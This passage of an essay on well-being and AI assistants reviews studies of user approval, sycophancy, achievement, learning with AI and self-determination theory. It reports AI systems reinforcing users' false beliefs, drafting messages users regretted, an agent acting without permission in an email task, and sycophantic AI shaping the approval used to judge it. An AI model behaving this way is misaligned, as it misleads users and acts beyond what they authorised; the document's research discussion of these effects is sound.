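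To study approval, Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs up than average. But the ratings differed when there were signs that the potential harm had happened:

- **Actions that didn't fit the user's values.** Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted, often to partners or relatives, and then regretted it with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Approval of conversations in this category was well below average.
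- **False beliefs.** Some users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories and acted on them. Approval was above average, and most of these users still held the beliefs when the conversation ended.

Later disapproval therefore identifies only the mistakes that people discover. A user who sends a cold message to her sister will probably get a reply that makes her regret it, but a user who thinks his neighbours are spying on him may never find out that he is wrong.

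Sharma and colleagues could see only one conversation at a time, so they missed anyone who regretted a message but did not return to that conversation to complain. The regret they detected is therefore best treated as a minimum. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

### Asking again after days or weeks

Researchers can detect changes of mind by contacting the same people again after a conversation. In a UK AI Security Institute trial with 2,302 people in Britain, most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with OpenAI's GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had sought personal advice said they had followed it.

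When asked whether the advice had made them feel better, people who followed it gave ratings about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who didn't. But the difference was just as large for suggestions about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues also combined several questionnaires on mood and mental health into a single well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had sought personal advice scored slightly lower than the hobby group, and at the follow-up there was no clear difference.

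This trial measured approval after people had time to act, which is closer to the information Ines's assistant would need. It gives designers good reason not to treat compliance as a sign of benefit. However, everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the results don't show whether personal advice from AI is better or worse than no conversation.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, repeatedly asked people for their opinions. They altered the internal activations of a language model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and sociable. 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth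 session, the gap was 4 points.

People's sadness about the conversations ending rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with the warmer versions. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting without liking, the pattern that Robinson and Berridge describe in addiction. The sadness alone is weak evidence for this, because it rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access, and people are often sad when something good ends. But participants also felt less understood as the weeks went on, and four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health. Both findings fit the wanting-without-liking interpretation better than the idea that participants were developing a valuable friendship.

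People can also approve of a result but object to how it came about. In *Assistant or Actor?*, a 2026 study of students using a general-purpose AI agent, the 20 participants generally rated the agent's work as successful, but many regretted that it had acted without permission, which the study calls "delegation regret". All 20 said the riskiest part of an email task was that the agent did not ask for confirmation. The sample is very small, but it illustrates the kind of objection a survey would miss if it asked Ines only whether she was glad she joined the choir.

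The table compares what these studies asked and when.

| Study | What it measured | When | Kind of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khambatta and colleagues | Ideal preferences, then enjoyment and feeling better off | Before and just after reading | Considered, in advance; then immediate |
| Milli and colleagues | Whether users wanted more tweets like this one | Once, outside normal use | Briefly considered |
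| Cheng and colleagues | Quality, trust and wish to return | Just after the advice | Immediate |
| Sharma and colleagues | Thumbs up or down, and remarks showing regret | Within one conversation | Immediate, with some later regret |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Whether advice had made people feel better | Two to three weeks later | Later |
| Kirk and colleagues | How engaging the AI was, and sadness when conversations ended | Daily or weekly for four weeks | Immediate, repeated |
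| *Assistant or Actor?* | Success of the work, and feelings about unauthorised actions | During and after a set of tasks | Approval of the result and of the method |

None of these studies asked people to think at length, with good information, about whether something was worth having in their lives. The "ideal" question in the news experiment comes closest, but participants answered it for dozens of articles in a row.

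### Why approval is hard to measure

All the surveys rely on self-report. Participants in the advice trial may have said they followed the advice because they thought the researchers hoped so, or because they misremembered the fortnight in their own favour. Answers about regret can also depend on how the guidance is labelled. In *Guidance Source Matters*, a 2025 study of people preparing and analysing data, participants reported a median regret of 5.0 about relying on guidance labelled as AI, 2.0 for guidance labelled as coming from an expert or a group of analysts, and 3.5 for unlabelled guidance. Regret about using AI may therefore partly reflect a person's opinion of AI, so designers who want to know whether the choir suits Ines should ask her about the choir rather than about her regret over using AI.

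Drop-out can inflate approval figures because people who are unhappy with a product often stop using it and ignore its surveys. Suppose an assistant persuades 1,000 people to join choirs, and a year later 400 of them answer a survey, of whom 360 are glad they joined. The company could report 90% approval, but if only 120 of the 600 who didn't answer are glad, the true figure is 48%.

The trials that paid participants kept most of them. About 95% returned for the follow-up on personal advice, and 89% completed the four weeks of daily conversations. Retention is harder in longer studies of ordinary users. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion chatbot service Character.AI and reached only 439 of them again about a year later. It found that using chatbots for companionship predicted lower well-being, because people who did so had less human contact. The researchers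 applied a statistical correction for drop-out, which works only if they correctly modelled who tends to leave. Their analysis also included 108 people who had stopped using chatbots, whom a survey of current users alone would have missed.

How long researchers should wait before asking is also unclear. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the first day's ratings made warm AI look more appealing than it proved to be. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, personal advice would have looked worse for people in an early check than it did two weeks later. Waiting longer lets novelty and discomfort fade, but it also gives people time to forget, or to get used to something they would once have refused. The woman who spent fifteen years in a convent would have approved of it in almost every survey until she lost her faith. No waiting period is correct for every purpose, so the best policy is to ask several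 times and report how the answers change.

The hardest problem is that a system can shape the approval that researchers use to judge it. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to an AI model about relationships every day for five days. With each day, participants on average felt closer to the model and rated it as more competent and useful. By the end, they were also more likely to agree that it is acceptable for people to seek care and friendship from chatbots and to share intimate information with them. Tailoring the model to each person had little effect on these changes, which mostly came with repeated use.

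The participants may have learned from experience that the model was more helpful than they expected, as a boy can learn to love the piano by playing it. Or daily use may have weakened a sensible reluctance. The trial can't distinguish these explanations. Because every group talked to an AI model, it also can't rule out that answering the same questions for five days changed people's answers.

A system can also win approval by making the alternatives less attractive. After the five days, participants in two of Akbulut and colleagues' three groups were less comfortable asking other people for advice than before. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* is a larger project, with five studies from 2026 and 3,075 participants. One study lasted three weeks and compared sycophantic, neutral and challenging AI with no AI at all, so it is better suited to detecting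 such effects. The project found that sycophantic AI made dealing with other people seem harder and less rewarding. If that happened to Ines, she might sincerely prefer her assistant's company to a choir's, partly because the assistant had made the choir less appealing to her.

### Measured approval and objective value

A joint-necessity theorist can use these studies to find out whether someone has the attitude the theory requires, but only after deciding which attitude that is. In the news experiment, people enjoyed the actual articles more but considered the ideal articles a better use of their time. The actual articles therefore did better at meeting the attitude condition if well-being requires enjoyment, while the ideal articles did better if it requires endorsement. More participants would make the estimates of both differences more precise, but wouldn't settle which attitude matters.

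Surveys are much less help with the other condition, objective value. Rawls's grass counter would answer every question in the table very favourably, and a contented musician might give the same answers. A theorist who believes that only the musician's life contains something worthwhile must base that belief on something other than the survey.

Approval can still be indirect evidence of value. If people who know several ways to spend an evening keep choosing to sing together, for years and without pressure, the simplest explanation may be that singing together is good in some way. This evidence is stronger when people have tried the alternatives and nobody profits from their approval. Users of a commercial assistant often haven't tried the alternatives, and often someone does profit from their approval.

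Researchers already judge some outcomes by standards that don't depend on users' approval. Sharma and colleagues say that people must discover their own values and that AI systems should not come with a predetermined set of good values. Yet they count a false belief as disempowering even when the user is delighted with it. Cheng and colleagues likewise treat it as a harm that advice made people less willing to apologise, even though those people liked the advice. Both judgements are reasonable, and a hybrid theorist would welcome them.

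Designers therefore need an argument about value as well as a survey. Suppose a company randomly assigned lonely volunteers to a year of choir practice or a year of evening conversations with its assistant, nobody dropped out, and the two groups were equally glad at the end. A subjectivist could conclude that both groups did equally well. A hybrid theorist who thinks human friendship is worth more than its imitation would say the singers did better, and would have to defend that claim on grounds other than the volunteers' answers.

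## Goods that depend on a person's own effort, and AI that does the work

An AI assistant can find Ines a choir and put the rehearsals in her calendar, but it can't learn the alto part for her. If it sang the part through a hidden speaker while she mouthed the words, the audience might hear a better concert, but Ines would not have sung in it. Singing well is an agency-dependent good, one that a person can have only through their own effort, choice or skill. So are achievements, other skills and much of what people value in understanding a subject. A person can authorise an assistant to do almost anything in their name, but the assistant can't give them these goods by doing the work itself.

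### Why nobody else can supply them

Raz (2004), in *The role of well-being*, describes well-being as "a wholehearted and successful pursuit of valuable relationships and goals". On his view, the success has to come through the person's own efforts. For example, a woman might campaign for ten years to clean up a polluted river, only for a new owner who has never heard of her to buy the factory upstream and stop the pollution to save money. A desire theorist can say that she got what she wanted. On Raz's view, her pursuit didn't succeed, because her efforts didn't cause the cleanup. She could have had help, though. If her lawyers had won a case using evidence she collected, the success would have been partly hers.

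Robert Nozick reaches a similar conclusion with a machine that is less famous than his experience machine. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines a "result machine", which produces in the world any result that its user would produce. Suppose a man would have written a good novel about his grandmother's village. The machine prints it. The novel is real and so are its readers, so nobody has deceived him, but he hasn't written a novel. Nozick says that the most disturbing thing about such machines is "their living of our lives for us". (Dworkin's challenge model, on which living well is a kind of performance, has the same implication.)

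A desire theorist can explain what is missing if the man wanted to write the novel himself, not just to have it exist. Nozick would not accept this as the whole explanation. In a later passage he argues that contact with reality, including "altering it and creating new actuality ourselves", matters whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it matters.

A chatbot that writes novels is more like Nozick's result machine than his experience machine, because the novel really exists. But the result machine produces what its user would have written, whereas a chatbot may produce something the user would never have thought of, so the user may contribute even less to the novel.

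Neither Raz nor Nozick specifies how much a person has to contribute. Gwen Bradford's theory of achievement is more definite. Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, summarises it as a difficult and competent process that culminates in a product:

- **A process and a product.** The product need not have any value. When Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay first climbed Everest, the product was two men on top of a mountain.
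- **Difficulty.** Reaching the same summit by helicopter is hardly an achievement. Difficulty also depends on the person, so tying his shoelaces is an achievement for Jim, who has only one arm, but not for most adults.
- **Competence.** The person must understand what they are doing well enough to deserve credit for the result. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Intrinsic Value of Achievements* (2017) explains that this is why winning the lottery is no achievement, however hard it is to win. Luck can still play a part, as it did in the development of penicillin.

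Bradford draws on a form of perfectionism to explain how difficulty could make something good. Perfectionism is the view that exercising characteristic human capacities is good for people. She counts the will as one of these capacities, and difficult activities exercise it more than easy ones do. This seems to imply that we should wash our clothes by hand. Bradford replies that people do choose this sort of thing in their free time, for example when they bake bread although they could easily buy better. On her account, a washing machine takes away a small good but leaves time for larger ones, since most of us have more valuable achievements to pursue than laundry.

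### The achievement gap

In *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, Danaher and Nyholm (2020) argue that automation will make it harder for people to achieve things at work. They begin with Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion at the board game Go, who lost 4–1 to DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2016. He retired in 2019, saying he could no longer be at the top even if he became number one.

Danaher and Nyholm assess an achievement by four factors: the value of the output, how far the person caused it other than by luck, what it cost them in effort, time and stress, and how voluntary it was. They think automation tends to reduce the first three. If a machine takes over a whole job, the worker obviously achieves nothing in that job any more. The more interesting cases are those in which people keep their jobs but share the work:

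- Engineers who design a car for robots to build still do the creative part.
- Mechanics who maintain the robots have a supporting role, like a touring musician's road crew.
- Warehouse workers who follow a route that an algorithm has planned have little chance to use judgement.

Even people who build and supervise an AI may lose goods that depend on their own effort. AlphaGo's programmers did both, but its winning moves surprised them. Danaher and Nyholm therefore deny that the programmers were responsible for those moves in any meaningful sense.

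They differ from Bradford about effort. If Mozart could compose an opera with less effort than a lesser composer, they say, his opera need not be any less of an achievement. Bradford could reply that Mozart had trained since childhood, but the example suggests that skill matters more than effort. This affects how we think about AI. If effort is valuable in itself, people lose something of value whenever a tool saves them effort. They lose very little if the value lies mainly in skill and the tool leaves the skilled part to them.

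Lee Sedol is a poor example of an achievement gap. AlphaGo didn't play his moves for him, and he could have gone on beating human opponents with the same skill and effort as before. He lost the chance to be the best player, human or machine. Hardly anyone has that chance in any activity, and people still bake their own bread without being the best bakers.

Sedol's profession is also a game, and *The AI Extended Student Mind* quotes Bernard Suits's definition of playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A player has a reason to leave the obstacles in place that a doctor lacks. If a doctor refused to use a more accurate diagnostic tool because she wanted the achievement of diagnosing cancer herself, she would be putting her own good ahead of her patients'. AI therefore threatens achievement most in work that other people depend on, because it would often be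 wrong to keep that work difficult.

*The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (Scripter 2024), the most detailed reply to Danaher and Nyholm, also uses doctors as its main example. It distinguishes the claim that automation will remove some achievements from the claim that it will leave people with fewer overall. Scripter accepts the first claim but thinks nobody has established the second, because automation can also create achievements in two ways. Achievement spread occurs when automating one part of a job lets less skilled people succeed at the job's larger aim. For example, a rural doctor with an AI diagnostic tool might save patients she would otherwise have lost. An achievement swap occurs when automation frees time for other worthwhile tasks. Scripter quotes an economist who says statistical software replaced difficult and onerous calculations with difficult but enjoyable work on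 models.

The economist's case is convincing, because the work that remained was at least as skilled as the work he lost. Achievement spread is less secure. Scripter imagines "Techno-Healers", ordinary people whose technology lets them cure any illness with a touch, and he concedes that healing might then no longer be an achievement. He thinks real doctors are different, at least in the near and middle term, because treating patients, operating on them and comforting them would still be hard. So the argument gets weaker as AI systems take over more of these tasks. The rural doctor's patients benefit either way, but her share in their recovery shrinks with each task she hands over.

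Scripter also argues that Danaher and Nyholm misdescribe the warehouse workers. Choosing a route between the shelves was never much of an achievement, but the algorithm does take away the workers' autonomy. This seems right, and it affects the remedy, because more challenging work would not help someone who objects to software monitoring and directing their every step.

Other critics accept that automation takes something away but describe the loss differently. Tigard (2021), in *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, thinks the concept of an achievement gap rests on ambiguities, though Scripter reports that Tigard still expects people to miss opportunities to achieve things. Scripter also discusses Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther, who worry that full automation would remove the point of trying, because a person can't sensibly strive to produce something valuable if a machine will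 produce it regardless.

Danaher and Nyholm suggest four remedies. Employers could improve other aspects of work, such as autonomy and companionship. They could keep some craft work for people, such as carving individual designs on factory-made furniture. Workers could learn to take more pride in what their team produces. Or people could look for achievement outside work, in sport, art and family projects. Danaher and Nyholm doubt that better morale will mean much to someone whose only task is stapling paper, and they suspect that finding achievement elsewhere may be the ultimate solution. That would require people to have enough time and money for hobbies, and not to hand their hobbies over to machines as well.

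### What help takes away and what it adds

Whether help costs a person an agency-dependent good depends on which part of the work it replaces. It can have three effects, which Ines's choir illustrates:

- **It removes effort that was part of the good.** Software corrects her pitch, so the recording is in tune although she wasn't.
- **It removes drudgery around the good.** The assistant finds the sheet music and arranges lifts to rehearsals.
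- **It makes a harder good attainable.** The assistant plays the other parts while she practises, and she learns a piece that she could not have learned from the page.

The same task can be drudgery for one person and part of the good for another. RAND's *In Defense of Drudgery* (2025) describes learning to draft engineering drawings with a pencil and gum eraser, a skill that computer-aided design made obsolete, "for the better", but also argues that drudgery sometimes helps people develop understanding. A student may learn how parts fit together by drawing them, while an engineer who has drawn thousands learns nothing from drawing another. An AI assistant therefore can't tell drudgery from worthwhile effort without knowing something about the person and their goals.

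### A wedding speech

Suppose Owen has to give a speech at his sister's wedding, and that he could produce an equally good one in any of these ways:

- **An AI writes it.** He types in his sister's name and three facts about her, and reads out the result.
- **An AI helps him edit it.** He writes twelve rambling minutes. The assistant suggests that the story about the ferry should come last and that he could cut the rest of the holiday, and he rewrites the speech himself.
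- **He practises it with an AI.** He writes the speech alone, but speaking in public terrifies him. He delivers it to the assistant every night for two weeks, and it tells him whenever he rushes.

The practice makes a harder good attainable for Owen, who might otherwise have mumbled through his speech or refused to give it. The editing saves him some of the work of structuring the speech, which a keen writer might have wanted to do alone, but he still decides what to say about his sister and how to say it.

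When the AI writes the speech, it replaces effort that was part of the good. *The text is not the product*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, similarly argues that a humanities course aims to produce people who understand certain things, and who can write good essays as a by-product. A wedding speech also does more than entertain the guests. To write one, Owen has to spend some evenings thinking about what his sister means to him, and she will probably value the speech partly because he did.

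Theories of well-being disagree about whether the speech the AI wrote benefits Owen. Adams's theory is about enjoying the good, and a person can benefit from enjoying something excellent without having made it, as people do with sunsets. The speech is funny and moving, and Owen loves reading it and hearing his sister laugh, so on this theory it benefits him. Raz's theory is about pursuing the good, so the answer depends on what Owen was pursuing. If his goal was to tell his sister in his own words what she means to him, he failed, because the words weren't his. If he only wanted the guests to laugh, he got what he wanted, but his own efforts contributed so little that he can hardly count it as his success. Either way, Raz's theory implies that the speech does little or nothing for him.

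The two theories can agree on some cases. If Owen is proud because he has persuaded himself that he wrote the speech, he is enjoying a good he doesn't have, so an enjoyment theorist who requires the good to be real will not count that pleasure either. An enjoyment theorist can also count achievement as a good, which makes the speech Owen edits better for him than the one he merely reads out, because he has one more good to enjoy. Both theories can also accept that he does best by writing his own speech.

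Each theory seems to be partly right about the version of the speech the AI writes. Owen had a lovely evening, and it is hard to believe that this did nothing for him. But a cousin in the audience had much the same pleasure. If giving the speech did no more for Owen than hearing it did for her, he missed something he could have had and she could not.

Owen could also use the AI in a way that doesn't fit neatly into any of the three versions, by spending three hours rejecting drafts until one expresses exactly what he means. The AI would type every word, but Owen would have worked hard and used his knowledge of his sister to guide the result. The Crooked Timber post raises the question of whether people will come to claim authorship of their prompts rather than of the finished text, and here Owen could fairly claim some credit. Because public speaking frightens Owen so much, reading out even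 the laziest version might be an achievement by Bradford's standards.

He might also have good reason to let the AI write the speech. If he doesn't care about speeches and spends the time with his sister instead, he may be better off. This resembles one of Scripter's swaps.

### Motivation and quality at work

Several studies have tested whether people who receive help from AI care less about their work or do it less well. *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with professional illustrators. AI sped up the early stages of a picture but sharply reduced how much further effort improved it, so many of the illustrators accepted a worse final picture to save time. The quality of the picture is part of the achievement, so this is fairly direct evidence that they achieved less on that task. It isn't evidence that they were worse off overall,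 since they may have had something better to do with the time.

*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* reports a related result about writing. When people had only a passive role in the early, creative part of a task, both their satisfaction and the quality of the work could suffer. Better writers may lose more when they are left out of this stage, as we would expect if it is where writers use much of their skill.

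Lee, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied how people feel about such work in a preregistered experiment with 269 participants and a survey of 270. According to beSpacific's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness*, relying on AI reduced people's confidence in their abilities and their sense that the work was their own and meaningful. Collaborating actively with the AI lessened these effects.

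These feelings matter to whether a person has the attitude that a hybrid theory requires, but not to whether the work has objective value. On Wolf's account, for example, work can feel meaningful without being so. Confidence may be valuable mainly as a means, because people who doubt their abilities tend to give up. But psychologists who treat competence as a basic psychological need would give confidence a larger role.

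### Learning with AI

Skills are a clearer case, because tests can show whether a person has them. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey different kinds of help while they practised mathematics. One group used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints rather than answers. A control group had only textbooks and notes. During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group, and those with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In a later exam without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the control group, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same (Knowledge at Wharton, *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*).

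The students had relied on GPT Base to do the problems for them. Marks on practice problems matter only as a means to learning, and here they were a misleading measure of it. The exam is a better measure of mathematical knowledge, which many objective lists include. It also shows the limits of GPT Tutor, which more than doubled practice scores but left students knowing no more than those who used a textbook. Both tools ran on GPT-4, which is much weaker than current models. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, but students would be no less tempted to copy its answers.

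Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar effect among adults. They asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete two coding tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. Some, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request, while the others coded by hand. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a quiz immediately afterwards, they averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, probably because people without AI made more errors and had to fix them.

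Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the AI. The four participants who let it write everything finished fastest, but they belonged to a set of heavy users who averaged below 40%. The seven who asked it only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves were the second-fastest group and were among those who averaged 65% or more. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious engineers may simply have asked better questions. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) adds that the effect is likely to be larger with agents that carry out whole tasks, which the experiment did not use.

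For most engineers, being able to find errors is a means to working software and to supervising AI that writes code. For someone who loves programming, it may also be good in itself. The quiz can't distinguish these people or show whether the difference in scores lasts. A trial with undergraduates suggests that it may. Hendrick, in *The Death of the University Degree*, reports that Barcaui gave students a surprise test 45 days after they had studied a topic. Those who had studied with ChatGPT got 57.5% right, compared with 68.5% for those who had studied without it.

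A more recent trial of an AI tutor, in Sierra Leone, had a better result. The preregistered trial, described in Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), included 1,763 students in 48 classrooms. For eight weeks, teachers in the AI group used a version of Gemini designed for guided learning in half of their mathematics lessons. Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations, which Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* equates to 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress.

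One plausible reason this tutor did better than GPT Base is how students used it. A teacher led the lesson, and Google reports that in over 90% of conversations students were trying to build understanding rather than just asking for answers. Google was testing its own product, so independent researchers should repeat the trial. Still, the result is good evidence that AI can help people acquire an agency-dependent good.

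A joint-necessity theorist would also want to know whether these students came to enjoy mathematics or care about it, which test scores don't measure. If a student in Port Loko learned a year's worth of algebra and found all of it tedious, on this theory she is in the same position as the reluctant chemistry student. Her algebra may get her into a better school, but it isn't yet good for her in itself.

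### When an assistant should hold back

GPT Tutor protected students' learning by withholding help they would often have liked. An assistant that treated Owen this way would respond to his request for a speech by asking three questions about his sister. That may be the only way to help him write his own speech, but it is also paternalistic if he has asked for a finished text and means it.

Schools can reasonably impose this restriction, as they do when they give out textbooks without the answers, and adults can impose it on themselves. Anthropic points out that Claude Code and ChatGPT already offer learning modes meant to build understanding. Someone who switches one on is asking the assistant to withhold some help, as Hurka's philosopher might ask his wife to hide the remote control. This differs from endorsing a good in general terms, because the user knows exactly what the assistant will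 refuse to do and can switch the mode off.

Most people won't think to choose a mode before a wedding, so the assistant could ask Owen once whether he wants a draft or help writing his own speech. Answering takes a second, and many people would be glad to have written their own wedding speech, so the question is worth the interruption. It wouldn't be for a letter to the gas company. If Owen wants the draft, the assistant should write him a good one.

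## Self-determination theory: needs, endorsement and technology design

In the self-determination theory of the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, people act autonomously when they act willingly and in line with their own goals and values. So if Owen asks for a finished speech and means it, he acts autonomously even though he depends on his assistant. Deci and Ryan count autonomy among three basic needs that everyone must satisfy to be psychologically healthy. The other two are competence, the sense of being effective at what one does, and relatedness, the sense of being close to other people.

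Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2014), in *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures*, distinguish autonomy from independence. Many people confuse the two, which makes the theory sound like a Western preference for self-reliance. But a person can willingly depend on others because she values doing so, while others can pressure her into acting alone. When they wrote a questionnaire for use in four countries, Chen and colleagues dropped the statement "I feel free to do things my own way" because "my own way" may suggest independence in Chinese. So Ines can hand her whole calendar to an assistant without losing autonomy, provided she wants it to run her week.

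### Reasons for acting

Deci and Ryan also rank motives by how autonomous they are. From least to most autonomous, Ines might practise her alto part for any of these reasons:

- **External regulation:** the conductor will be annoyed if she doesn't.
- **Introjected regulation:** she would feel guilty if she skipped it, so she now puts the pressure on herself.
- **Identified regulation:** she thinks practice is worthwhile because she wants the choir to sing well.
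- **Integrated regulation:** practising also fits her other values and her idea of who she is.
- **Intrinsic motivation:** she enjoys it.

Identification and integration come closest to endorsement, because someone with these motives considers the activity worthwhile. Guilt also comes from inside a person, but acting from guilt isn't endorsing the activity. Enjoyment isn't endorsement either, because people can enjoy things they see little value in.

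Researchers often combine four of these motives into a relative autonomy index:

2 × intrinsic + identified − introjected − 2 × external

Each term is a person's average agreement with several statements. The *User Motivation Inventory*, a questionnaire about technology, asks for example whether people would feel guilty if they stopped using a product, and whether its benefits are important to them. Suppose Ines and Marek, a bass in her choir, each practise for twenty minutes a day with an app that tells the conductor who has practised. They rate their motives from 1 to 7:

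| Motive | Ines | Marek |
|---|---|---|
| External | 1 | 5 |
| Introjected | 2 | 6 |
| Identified | 6 | 5 |
| Intrinsic | 6 | 2 |
| Relative autonomy index | 12 + 6 − 2 − 2 = 14 | 4 + 5 − 6 − 10 = −7 |

The company that makes the app would see two equally loyal users, but Ines wants to practise and Marek mostly feels he has to.

A positive score doesn't always mean that intrinsic motivation is the main influence, although Manitoba Education says it does in a similar example about exercise, in which one person scores −8.5 and another 11.3. A singer who finds practice dull but important might score 7 for identification and 1 for everything else, for an index of 6. Someone who enjoys an app but thinks it a waste of time might score 7 for intrinsic motivation and 1 for everything else, for an index of 12. The app user therefore gets the higher index, even though only the singer endorses the activity.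 If we drop the double weights, the two tie at 6. A hybrid theorist who cares about endorsement would do better to look at the identification score by itself.

The index also assumes that the motives lie on a single line from controlled to autonomous. Critics have questioned this. If the assumption is right, neighbouring motives should occur together more often than distant ones, so guilt should go with identification more than with enjoyment. *Evaluating the Dimensionality of Self-Determination Theory's Relative Autonomy Continuum* (2017) describes a new test, in which several groups in the United States and Russia answered 24 questions about why they attended class, studied their subject or took responsibility. The results supported a single continuum.

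Even so, combining the answers into one number loses information. A person who agrees strongly with every statement gets the same score, 0, as a person who agrees with none. The conductor can't tell from Marek's −7 that he thinks practice is important, and would want to know this before deciding whether to switch off the reports.

### In what sense the theory is hybrid

Deci and Ryan's claim about needs is objective in form. They hold that everyone benefits from autonomy, competence and relatedness, regardless of how much a person or society values them. But autonomy consists in endorsing what one does, so people's attitudes still matter a great deal to their well-being.

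This makes the theory hybrid in a loose sense, but not a joint-necessity theory. If Ines's mother had nagged her into joining the choir, Ines would lack autonomy there, but she could still make friends and become a better singer. On Deci and Ryan's theory, she would then satisfy two of her three needs. Dworkin would say that rehearsals she does not endorse add nothing to her life. Self-determination theory is closer to the additive view he rejects, and closer still to Guy Fletcher's objective list, whose goods all involve positive attitudes.

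The theory also sets no standard for which activities are worth doing. If the icicle man freely chooses how he spends his winters, is good at the work and gets on well with his crew, he satisfies all three needs. A joint-necessity theorist could say his friendships benefit him, but would still deny that knocking down icicles does.

The questionnaires depart further from hybrid theories because they measure how people feel. Typical statements are "I feel my choices express who I really am" and "I feel capable at what I do". Dworkin's frightened convert could sincerely agree with the first, and Owen could agree with the second after persuading himself that he wrote a speech he didn't. Psychologists can reasonably reply that such cases are rare and that feelings are usually a fair guide, but an AI system that is good at producing these feelings could make such cases more common.

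### People who don't value the needs

Some psychologists think that needs are products of culture, and that people benefit mainly from satisfying the ones they have learned to value. Chen and colleagues tested this view against Deci and Ryan's in two studies.

The first study involved 685 adolescents in Belgium and China. They rated how far they had satisfied each need and how important it was to them, and answered questions about self-esteem and depression. Those who reported more autonomy and competence were psychologically better off. Relatedness made no separate difference once the researchers controlled for the other two needs. If satisfying a need benefited people because they valued it, the link between satisfaction and well-being would have been stronger among those who valued the need more. Chen and colleagues found no such pattern for any of the needs.

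In the second study, 1,051 university students in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States rated how much they wanted each need to be better satisfied. The researchers also measured need frustration, which is more than a lack of satisfaction. For example, a man with few friends has an unsatisfied need for relatedness, but others frustrate that need if they shut him out. Satisfaction of each need went with greater vitality, and frustration of each went with more depressive symptoms. These links were similar in all four countries and again did not depend on how much students wanted the need satisfied.

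These results seem to count against the resonance constraint, because people who cared less about closeness gained as much from it. Chen and colleagues also cite research in which people who dismissed close relationships as unimportant still benefited from them.

But hardly anyone in the first study was indifferent to the needs. On a five-point scale, the Belgians' average rating for the importance of relatedness was 4.68, and the lowest average for any need in either country was 3.93. The study mostly compared people who cared a lot with people who cared slightly less. In the second study, students who wanted more of a need tended to be those who lacked it, so a student with a low score might already have had plenty of friends rather than not caring about friendship. All the participants were students, and the researchers questioned each of them only once.

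The studies also can't test the weaker versions of the constraint. One statement used to measure relatedness is "I experience a warm feeling with the people I spend time with". Anyone who agrees with it already has the kind of feeling that Fanciullo's engagement constraint requires. The results are more of a problem for Dorsey, who requires people to value the good itself. He could answer that people who don't value closeness benefit only from the vitality it brings, which they do value.

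Researchers who measured need strength indirectly, through people's underlying motives, got a different result. As Chen and colleagues describe it, people with weak motives for achievement or affiliation also benefited from satisfying the corresponding need, but less than others did. The finding concerned people's experience of particular activities, such as their absorption in a sports course, rather than their general well-being. The looser kind of holism would predict this pattern, in which attitudes add to a benefit that doesn't require them.

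Later research has mostly agreed about autonomy and relatedness. *The Contribution of Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction to Psychological Well-Being* compares older people in China and France and finds that both needs are linked to well-being in largely the same way in the two countries, but that competence contributes to different degrees.

### Causes and constituents

Chen and colleagues call the needs "nutrients" and measure well-being separately, by life satisfaction, vitality and depressive symptoms. A philosopher can object that nutrients are good because of their effects. Vitamin C prevents scurvy, but nobody thinks a life goes better just because it contains vitamin C. If autonomy and closeness are like vitamins, self-determination theory explains what causes well-being but doesn't settle what well-being is.

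The evidence for the causal claim is of mixed quality. Peters, Calvo and Ryan (2018) cite several large meta-analyses in *Designing for Motivation, Engagement and Wellbeing in Digital Experience*. One combined 184 studies of health and found that patients whose carers supported their autonomy reported more need satisfaction, which predicted better health. Another, from 1999, combined 128 studies and found that rewarding people for doing or finishing an activity made them less intrinsically motivated to do it. This second result comes from experiments, so it is good evidence of causation, but it concerns motivation rather than well-being.

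Some of the correlations with well-being also arise partly from how the questions are worded. Agreeing with the statement "I feel like a failure because of the mistakes I make" counts as frustrated competence, and someone who agrees is likely to score high on a depression scale whatever the cause.

To see whether satisfying the needs is also good in itself, we can imagine a drug that gives a lonely woman all the vitality and life satisfaction that friends would have given her. If relatedness matters only because it causes these benefits, she is no worse off than a woman with friends. Most people who refuse Nozick's experience machine will think she is missing something. The thought experiment gives them a reason to count friendship as part of well-being, which no correlation between friendship and vitality could do.

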